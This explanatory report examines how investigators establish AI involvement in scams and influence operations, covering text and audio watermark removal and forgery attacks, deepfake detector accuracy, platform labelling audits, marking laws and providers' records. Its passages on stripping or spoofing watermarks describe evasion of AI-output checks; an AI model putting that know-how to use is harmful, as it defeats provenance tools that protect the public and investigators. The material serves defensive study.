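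Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on three watermarks. For the green-list method, the average detection score (*z*) fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the threshold that allows 5% false positives. GPT-4 rated the attacked texts slightly worse than the originals, averaging −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this average covers only successful attacks.

Two years later, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. For the mixing assumption, they took two answers to the same request, changed one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the changed text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the changes had not produced anything like a random good answer. For the quality assumption, they compared automatic judges with people's ratings of changed texts. The best judge scored 77% on a measure that combines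 both kinds of error, and such errors add up over many changes.

Attacks on three watermarks, including the green-list method, succeeded 26% of the time on average. Ten volunteers reviewed a sample of the successes, with at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack, and found that about 60% had made the text worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore estimate that only about 10% of attacks removed the watermark without lowering the text's quality. The results varied widely, and one combination worked about 49% of the time even after this correction.

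These results make the theorem less threatening in practice, but they don't show that watermarks are safe. The two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for removing a mark. An attacker only has to reach some unmarked text, which can happen long before the changes erase every trace of the original. The mixing assumption failed in every test, yet the attack still had a 26% success rate.

Neither study tested scam messages, where the assumptions seem more plausible than for essays. A scammer can judge an opening message by whether people reply, and a slightly clumsy one may work just as well. Many friendly greetings are also of similar quality, and a few changes can turn one into another. Later messages allow less freedom because they have to match what the victim already knows and get the payment details right. A scammer who doesn't speak the victim's language may also be unable to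 judge the wording without asking another model.

However, the theorem hardly matters for a 25-word greeting, because a checker would probably fail to detect the watermark even if no one had tried to remove it. It matters more for the long articles on a fake institute's website, which contain enough text for a clear signal. Propagandists may also accept some loss of quality in those articles, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues counted any such loss as a failed attack.

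Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker has only models weaker than the watermarked one, since an attacker with an equally good model could use that from the start. For many scams, a weaker model without a watermark writes well enough, so the operator has no mark to remove. Weak watermarks are still useful against operators who post a chatbot's answer unchanged, as some do.

### Forged marks

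A high *z* score means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern. To conclude that a particular model wrote the text, an investigator must also rule out forgery, in which someone puts the model's mark on text it did not write. Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing" and "spoofing" among the weaknesses of watermarks like SynthID-Text. Stealing means learning enough about a secret pattern to imitate or remove it, and spoofing means making other text appear to carry the mark.

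Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a provider can publish its method of checking for watermarks or keep it private. Publishing everything needed to recreate the green lists lets any journalist test a post, but it also lets anyone forge the mark by composing a text out of green words. Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but outsiders then have to trust the provider's answer.

Even rare forgeries can matter more than chance errors. Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from a model that watermarks its text, and that the detector catches 98.4% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.003% of the rest. A flagged message has a 97% chance of having come from the model. If one in 1,000 of the other messages carried a forged watermark, that chance would fall to 49%. The danger is greater for any single important text, because a forger would choose it for its effect. For instance, an operator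 might forge a chatbot's watermark in a genuine leaked document to discredit it.

A genuine watermark can mislead. If someone has Claude translate a real politician's speech, the translation will carry Claude's watermark, although the politician supplied every idea in it. Someone can also reverse the meaning of a watermarked text by changing a few words. Making a watermark more robust to honest editing also makes it more robust to this kind of tampering.

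A model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. This could matter for open-weight models, some of which already produce text so similar to Claude's that other models misclassify it as Claude's. Unless a provider has checked that such models do not trigger its detector, a positive result is weaker evidence that its own model wrote the text.

### Who marks text, and who can check

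Watermarking became much more common in 2026, mainly because EU law now requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. Google was already marking Gemini's responses in 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, and in October OpenAI announced textGrain for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming assistant. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models that support the watermark, though it warned that six older ones don't always carry it.

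| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Responses from the Gemini chatbot | Anyone with Google's key |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | Approved organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, and API text if the customer turns the mark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
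| Open-weight models | Text from any copy whose user adds a mark | Whoever has that user's key |

OpenAI's watermarking rules leave large gaps for investigators. By default, the mark depends on the user's location, not the readers', so German posts generated outside the EU would not carry it. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API decide whether to mark the output, and a fraud gang running an automated chatbot this way would have no reason to do so.

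According to United Nations University, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content excludes texts under 200 tokens. Most comments and chat messages are shorter than that, so the code doesn't cover them.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem for watermarking. SynthID-Text changes how software picks each word from the model's probabilities, and anyone who downloads a model controls that software. A developer could try to build a mark into the model itself, but can't make people use that model instead of an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open-weight models is difficult.

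An investigator also needs access to a separate detector for each provider's mark. Anthropic's key can't reveal a mark from Google or OpenAI, even if two companies use the same method. Rijo reports that OpenAI restricts access to its detector because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. The tool shows only whether it found an OpenAI mark, and detecting a mark doesn't identify the user. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the person, organisation or conversation.

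### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A detected mark is mainly evidence for model attribution, so investigators can use it to decide which company to ask for records. It suggests that a particular provider's model chose many of the words, but Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects a few commas, it may choose too little of the text to leave a detectable mark. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word. If the operators of the International Burke Institute had used Claude to translate their Slavic drafts, the German text could have carried its mark, which would have shown investigators that a generative model did the translating. The mark would not have shown whether a person or another model wrote the drafts.

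The strength of the evidence depends on the same numbers as for a detector, except that the base rate is now the share of messages that come from one provider's watermarked models. The next table assumes a share of 5%.

| Test | Marked texts caught | False positives | Chance the model was involved if the checker finds a mark | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 200 tokens, unedited | 98.4% | 0.003% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
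| textGrain, 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| textGrain, a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 1% | 47% | 4.2% |

The strength of a positive result depends largely on the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a positive result on unedited text is a good lead but not proof, while one on edited text is about as likely to be wrong as right. A provider that reports a watermark should give the score or the false positive rate, because "detected" could describe any of these results.

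A missing mark is much weaker evidence about whether someone used AI at all. The message may have come from an unmarked model or another provider, it may have been too short for the mark to be detected, or an operator may have rewritten it. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that AI made a message at 50%, and 30% of AI-made messages come from one provider's marked models. If that provider's detector catches 80% of marked texts with a 1% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the chance only to 43%. If editing has cut the detection rate to 17%, the chance is still 49%.

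## Marks and detectors for voices, images and video

A 25-word message leaves little room for a watermark because the model chooses so few words. A photograph has millions of pixels and a second of recorded speech has thousands of sound samples, so a generator can hide a much stronger signal in them. These files can also carry a signed record of their history, which text loses when someone pastes it into a post. But people often crop, compress, screenshot and re-upload files, and each of these steps can destroy evidence unintentionally.

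### Three kinds of evidence

A forensic detector is a classifier, like Pangram, but it looks for traces that generators leave in a file, such as unusual noise in an image. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) that the useful traces in video were mostly flaws within single frames, rather than inconsistencies between frames. A detector needs no help from the company that made the generator, but it usually can't identify which model made the file.

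A watermark in an image or recording works like one in text, except that the provider's software hides the pattern in slight changes to the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID also marks images, video and audio. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google designed it to stay detectable after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots the file.

The main standard for provenance records, called Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI service records what it did and adds a cryptographic signature. If anyone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. A valid record is precise evidence. One on a video from OpenAI's Sora, for example, included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

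*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that knowing a file's history doesn't establish whether its content is true. A camera that signs its photos would also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake. Anyone can delete the record of a file's history, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out, and people who run open-source generators on their own computers may never create one.

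| Evidence | What a positive result supports | After compression or re-uploading | After a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detector | AI made or altered the file | Often less accurate | Often less accurate |
| Watermark | A particular provider's model made the file | Often still detectable | Often still detectable in images |
| Provenance record | A particular program or device handled the file | Usually gone | Gone, because a screenshot is a new file |

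### Detectors outside the laboratory

For years, developers tested detectors on fakes that researchers had made for testing, and many detectors scored almost perfectly. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that those scores were a poor guide to performance on fakes in circulation. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on X or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. A team labelled each item real or fake, mostly by tracing it to its source.

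On this material, the AUROC of open-source detectors was lower than on the older test sets by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Most performed close to chance. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. The next table shows the best commercial result for each medium. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, so they are approximate.

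| | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | Chance a flagged item is fake, if 5% are | If half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | About 21% | About 16% | About 79% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | About 7% | Just under 40% | About 92% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | About 1% | Just under 80% | About 98% |

The image detector missed more fakes than the other two, but its flags were much more trustworthy. An overall accuracy figure hides this difference.

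Users mostly submitted items that they couldn't judge themselves, so the real ones were probably harder to classify than ordinary posts. A detector that screened ordinary posts might raise fewer false alarms than the 5% column implies. The audio figures are probably too favourable, because some of the labels depended on the detectors being tested. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was fake.

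Some of the poor open-source results came from weak tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one open-source image detector and raised its accuracy on the same collection from 63% to 81%, about the same as the best commercial product.

Commercial tools did similarly poorly on political fakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested them in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 94% on images and from 45% to 77% on video. Since most of the collection was fake, labelling everything fake would have scored 86% on images and 82% on video. Four of the nine image tools beat the corresponding score, but none of the three video tools did.

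The tools behind these scores made very different errors. One good image tool missed 24 of 200 fakes and flagged none of the 31 real images it processed. One video tool missed 93 of 141 fakes and flagged 3 of 32 real videos, while another missed only 24 fakes but flagged 19 real videos. (These counts follow from the published rates. The paper's discussion at one point says the first video tool mistook real videos for fakes, but the totals only add up if it missed fakes.) With so few real items, a tool that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 10%.

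Lin and colleagues also compressed, blurred and rotated the files, which made little difference to most detectors. They suggest that social media had already degraded the files. *LITE* (2026) cites recent studies in which accuracy fell markedly when cleaner files went through social media compression. An error rate measured on original files therefore doesn't apply to copies from a platform.

### Why a detector's score expires

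New generators leave different traces, so detectors also get worse with time. Richings and colleagues built a detector with an AUROC above 99.8% on current fakes, but the share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30% when they were made with techniques from six months later. *DF26* (2026) tested two video detectors on clips from newer generators. Their AUROCs fell from 94.3% and 92.3% on an older benchmark to 49.8% and 63.1% on the new clips, where guessing would score 50%.

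As detectors age, they seem to miss more fakes without raising many more false alarms. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) ran several detectors on 10,866 AI images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. The share they caught fell steadily over that period, while the false positive rate stayed about the same. If that pattern holds, a flag from an ageing detector is still useful evidence, but a clean result becomes nearly worthless. A low false positive rate can also make people trust clean results too much. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that the fakes a detector inevitably misses deserve the most attention when people are highly confident in the detector.

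Audio detectors have produced both the best and the worst figures. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's product, cites an October 2026 benchmark in which 13 systems scored above 95%. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes earlier detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard laboratory test but had error rates above 50% on recordings from elsewhere. Before relying on a score of 95%, an investigator would need to know whether the benchmark's recordings resembled the one under investigation.

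Most benchmarks represent phone calls especially poorly. A traditional phone line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the fine detail in a voice. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) tested detectors on speech from settings such as audiobooks, broadcasts, meetings and social media, and found that they failed worst in the channels attackers are likely to use. It concluded that an organisation shouldn't rely on a detector alone to decide, for instance, whether a caller may recover an account.

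### How well watermarks survive

The best recent evidence on how well image and video watermarks survive ordinary handling comes from an audit of social media platforms. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded copies where the platforms allowed it. Most of the provenance records were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived. This is encouraging for the SynthID watermark, but only five of the 17 files carried it, and nobody had tried to remove it.

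Deliberate removal is a harder test. Developers of audio watermarks often claim that their designs are robust after testing them against only a few attacks. *SoK* (2025) therefore classified 22 designs and built a common test with 22 types of removal attack in 109 variations. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a later attack against four audio watermarks on two collections of speech. On average, the attack removed the marks 92% of the time in one collection and 96% in the other, while leaving the words largely intact. Ding and colleagues designed the attack, so they had a reason to show it at its best, and their results cover only those four watermarks.

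Image watermarks face the same problem in principle, because the argument by Zhang and colleagues that a determined attacker can remove any watermark doesn't depend on the content being text. The European Broadcasting Union notes in a guide for journalists that internet users have already made tools they say can remove SynthID (EBU), but their claims don't show how often the tools work.

Looking for a mark has become much easier. OpenAI now puts SynthID in its images, and on 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website that checks files for marks from its own AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The service bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A journalist can therefore check one suspicious photo, but a researcher can't use the site to estimate how many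 of 10,000 posts carry a mark. As with text, failing to find a mark does very little to rule out AI use.

### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people will never run a file through a checking tool, so they depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. Four audits have tested whether platforms do this.

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* described posting one Sora video with its Content Credentials intact. All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description viewers had to open. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month and another in early 2026.

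| Audit | Material | Posts labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, early 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, posted on five platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of posts on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 posts on four platforms | 36 (61%) |

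Labelling seems to be improving, although the audits used different files and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second audit and 14 of 17 files in September. Some failures result from incompatible formats. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains a common format for photo metadata, says Meta's AI marks its images with a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't check (IPTC).

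All four audits were easy cases because the auditors knew that AI had made the files, left the marks in place and used well-known services. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts by other people and examined 500 closely. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "war" or "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning synthetic images or videos that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label. The true labelling rate for deepfakes in such posts could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes.

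A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a post is genuine. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a video is a deepfake. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and never label real videos, a missing label lowers that chance only to 40%. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite studies in which labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that was unlabeled.

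Stripping the records harms investigators more directly. A video saved from a platform may have lost a record of which tool generated it and when. An investigator should ask the platform for the file the operator uploaded, if the platform still has it.

### A cloned voice on the phone

Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her son. The caller says he has been in an accident and needs money for a lawyer. She sends it, then reaches her son, who has been at work all day. Nobody recorded the call, so there is no audio to test for signs that the caller used AI.

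None of the tools above can help, because there is no sound to examine. The phone company may know when the call was made, how long it lasted and which number it appeared to come from, though callers can fake the number. The bank knows where the money went. These records help to show that a fraud took place and might lead to the people behind it. If the son has posted videos of himself, a scammer could have used them to clone his voice, but millions of people post such videos, so they are weak evidence that one did. Strong evidence of AI would have to come from the scammers, such as a cloned voice on a seized computer or an account with a company that sells synthetic speech.

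The woman's account is good evidence of what the caller said and how convincing the voice was, but much weaker evidence of how the caller produced it. Her son's alibi shows that he was not the speaker, but the caller could have been a human impostor, helped by a bad line, some sobbing and the parent's fear. Chandra and colleagues, who had recordings they could replay, consider it impossible to tell a highly skilled impersonator from AI-generated audio by listening.

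Listeners aren't very good at the easier task of telling synthetic speech from real speech either. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 volunteers in an online game, with fakes from 138 systems. The volunteers recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7% in the earlier study. They did worst on fakes from commercial services, recognising 61.3%. An automatic detector was right 94.5% of the time, but Müller and Choong's team built it, and Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

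The volunteers called 71% of the fake clips fake, but also 36% of the real ones. If half the clips are fake, one that a volunteer calls fake has only a 66% chance of being fake. The volunteers were also calm, could replay each clip and knew they were looking for fakes. A mother judging a call she has received knows her son's voice far better than the volunteers knew the speakers' voices, but she heard it only once, in a panic, over the phone.

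A mother's conviction that the voice on the phone was her son's is evidence of AI use only if a cloned voice is more likely than a human impostor to convince her. Suppose police believe that one in five such calls uses a cloned voice. If clones convince parents three times as often as impostors do, a convincing voice raises the chance of AI use to 43%. If clones and impostors fool frightened parents equally often, the chance stays at 20%. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how often human impostors succeed.

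A saved voicemail would help considerably, because a detector could test it. The best commercial audio detector in the 2024 collection flagged fakes about 11 times as often as real recordings, so a flag would raise the chance that the voice was AI-generated from 20% to roughly 74%. The chance is probably lower for a phone recording. Several victims can also provide better evidence than one. If ten parents independently recognised their own sons and daughters in calls from the same gang, one talented mimic would be an unlikely explanation.

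Without such evidence, police should record the call as "suspected voice cloning" and count it separately from confirmed cases. Otherwise, totals built from victims' complaints, such as the FBI's, will partly reflect how many people have heard of voice cloning.

### Laws that require marks

The European Union, China and California now require companies to mark synthetic media.

| Place | Who must act | Main duty | When it applies |
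|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI | Mark output so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| EU | People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, except for purely personal purposes | Tell viewers or listeners that AI made or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |
| China | AI services and the platforms that distribute content | Add visible labels and hidden metadata, and check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
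| California | Providers whose AI systems have over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |

The EU originally planned to start all its marking duties in August 2026. An amending regulation then gave existing systems four more months (Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That extension ended on 2 December, and a provider that fails to comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). California first set 1 January 2026 as the start date for providers. A 2025 law, AB 853, postponed this to August and added the duties for platforms, as well as rules from 2028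 for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

The laws should produce more evidence about careless operators. Someone who uses a mainstream service to make a portrait of a fake analyst and posts it unchanged will increasingly leave a mark that identifies the service. California's rule could also lead platforms to keep records that most of them now delete.

Marking and disclosure rules will produce much less evidence about careful operators than about careless ones. A fraud gang can use an open-weight model or a foreign service that ignores the rules. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes applies to professional propagandists, but an operator who hides behind fake accounts is very unlikely to label the fakes. A court could punish the operator for omitting the label only after investigators had identified the operator and shown that AI made the video. By then, investigators would already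 have the evidence that the label was supposed to provide.

Better compliance could make counts of marked content more misleading. Suppose 90% of ordinary users' AI images carry a mark but only 20% of those from influence operations do. If operations make one in every 100 AI images, they will account for only about one in 450 of the marked ones. An agency that relied on marks would detect a lot of AI use but very little of it by the operators it was looking for.

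## What AI companies' records and operators' mistakes reveal

A provider may be able to recognise its own model's text without a detector or watermark, because it may still have a record of the model writing it. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of accounts that had broken its rules. Its records can show what an operator asked for and what the model answered, but it is usually harder to find out what the operator did next.

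### How a provider builds a case

In *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) suggested that providers could find accounts to investigate by looking for ones that produce many political messages in a short time, or by searching their records for posts from networks that a social media platform has removed. Platforms now pass leads to providers. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a pro-Russian account that wrote about African politics, and one from WhatsApp prompted it to investigate a Cambodian fraud network, as it explains in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

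Investigators then look for linked accounts and for signs of who is using them. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, people used a few accounts to draft emails to US officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consultancy supposedly based in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that the accounts likely originated in China.

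None of these clues would mean much alone, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share China's time zone and many honest customers use VPNs. Other links are much stronger. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information. In the fake dating agency case, some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

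Many requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, could come from either an operator or an ordinary customer. OpenAI's October 2025 report calls these requests a "gray zone", and the company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each request in isolation.

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask for help with an investment message is a scammer. A clue that is ten times as common among scammers as among other customers raises the chance that a customer is a scammer to only about one in 1,000. Three independent clues of that strength raise it to 9%. Language, time zone and location aren't independent, so together they raise it less than this. An email address that was also used in a phishing campaign can be stronger evidence than all three, because very few innocent customers would share one. OpenAI's February report doesn't include how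 often the company bans the wrong accounts, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real numbers.

### Matching a model's output to a public post

The case for AI assistance is much stronger when text from a provider's records also appears in public. One user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Six matches would not occur by chance, so they establish that ChatGPT wrote the tweets and connect the accounts to a common source. They don't show whether the ChatGPT user ran the accounts or supplied text to someone who did.

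The same tweets also provide a rare test of how much the AI-written text mattered. The most successful one got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The model and the prompt were the same, so audience size probably explains most of the difference.

To conclude that a model wrote a post, an investigator needs a record that closely matches the post's wording and predates it. The matching text must also appear in the model's answer, not just in the user's prompt, because people paste in published articles to translate or summarise them. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT edit an article the day before it appeared online. The records show that ChatGPT edited the article, but not that it wrote the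 first draft.

An AI company can match a published article to its own records even after someone has lightly disguised the text. Another article from the Rudnev campaign was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em dashes. A Ghanaian website published a pro-Russian article that the same change had left garbled. OpenAI could recognise both articles because it had the originals.

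Matching can also withstand heavier editing. Suppose a provider looks for runs of eight consecutive words that appear in both its records and a 500-word article. The article contains 493 such runs. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, about 10% of the runs survive, which leaves roughly 49. A few dozen identical runs would be very hard to explain by chance, whereas the same amount of editing cut detection of OpenAI's watermark to 17%. (Real edits aren't random, so these figures are only a guide.)

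A 25-word comment has only 18 runs of eight words, and fewer than two would survive on average. Common phrases may appear in the records of many innocent customers. If an operator has thoroughly rewritten or translated a text, the provider may have to rely on links, timing and the order of the facts, which are weaker evidence. OpenAI's February report doesn't give an error rate for its matches.

The next table shows what OpenAI could and couldn't establish in five cases from that report.

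| Operation | In OpenAI's records | Found elsewhere | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar-linked accounts | Seven tweets from one prompt | Six of them on X | How the tweets reached those accounts |
| Rudnev campaign | Articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish | Published on Facebook, YouTube and news sites | How news sites came to accept the articles |
| Fake consultancy | Draft emails to US officials and analysts | The company's website and LinkedIn profiles | Whether anyone sent the emails |
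| Fake dating agency | Messages to victims and estimates of how much to take from each | Advertisements on social media | Whether the scammers' figures were accurate |
| Fake law firms | Translated messages and a forged bar membership card | Websites, and a public warning from the FBI | How much money victims lost |

### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six parts.

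OpenAI then compared the report with public posts. The report named a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", a phrase that unrelated people were unlikely to use. OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on several platforms from late October onwards, along with memes that matched the plan. The user had submitted the plan about two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely that they were claiming a campaign they had only read about.

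The campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, since the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators may have used another image model.

If the user had not come back, OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had started. Its records would have contained only a refused request. A refusal can deny an operator help, but it can also leave the provider with less evidence.

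The same user had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger programme of influence operations. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The teams apparently ran the models on their own computers, so the companies that released them probably couldn't confirm it either. OpenAI also competes with the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen, which is another reason to look for independent confirmation.

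Internal reports are good evidence of what staff told their managers, but staff have reasons to exaggerate, so unflattering details are more believable than boasts. According to one report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

### Operators who use several models

Goldstein and Lohn predicted in 2023 that propagandists would move to open-weight models and to providers that monitored them less. Many now use several models at once, so each provider has only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI might have a record of the prompt for such a video, but only the other company could have a record of the video being made.

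The account that wrote about African politics asked ChatGPT to change an image that seemed to come from Google's Gemini, and the result became the banner of a Facebook page. In another case from OpenAI's October 2025 report, a Chinese-speaking phishing group used ChatGPT to research how DeepSeek could automate more of its work. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group went on to use DeepSeek that way.

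Providers can sometimes combine their findings. Anthropic's detailed public account of an influence operation it exposed in 2025 allowed OpenAI to link that operation to the same actor as one OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

A provider that finds no trace of an operation in its records can rule out its own model only if those records are complete and its search works. Goldstein and Lohn asked whether providers keep users' records and for how long. Even a perfect search, like a check for a watermark that finds none, reveals little about whether the operation used another provider's model. If an operation has a 50% chance of having used AI, and 40% of operations using AI use a particular provider, a perfect search there that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 38%.

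### Human work in AI-assisted operations

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre employed people in the region who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seemed to be these employees' own research rather than AI-generated.

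A perfect text detector would therefore have correctly labelled much of the centre's work "human", although the operation behind it used ChatGPT regularly. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. They used it less often to make fake material, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

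One of the internal reports described the widest-reaching influence operation that OpenAI had found. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. Polish coverage then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to call for an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. NPR links ChatGPT to the report about the scheme, but not to the impersonation. The operators also took credit for other events they hadn't caused, so their account of this one needs independent confirmation.

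Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' attempt to save work with AI had helped get them caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that had ChatGPT polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to keep their activities secret.

AI did more of the visible work in the Iranian operation. The operators invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT improve their long articles and draft their pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Linvill thinks that a few years ago, a similar Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. This expert judgement doesn't rest on a direct comparison, but it plausibly explains how AI may have helped get the articles published.

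### Prompts and refusals left in published text

People without access to a provider's records can sometimes catch operators who publish a chatbot's answer without reading it. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers and 24 were probably bots.

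The phrase is therefore good evidence that a tweet contains AI-written text, but weak evidence that the account is part of an operation. Yang and Menczer found one operation, a network of 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency, after noticing that some of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites. The accounts in the network used selfies from elsewhere on the internet, and they followed one another and replied to one another about 12 times as often as the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

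Yang and Menczer also tried the best text detectors then available, which couldn't reliably separate these accounts from human ones. Their search found the accounts only because the operators hadn't filtered out the AI's refusals, so it would have missed a similar network whose operators had.

Leftover text can also reveal an operator's instructions. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake US news site run by a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From then on, the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere on the same day.

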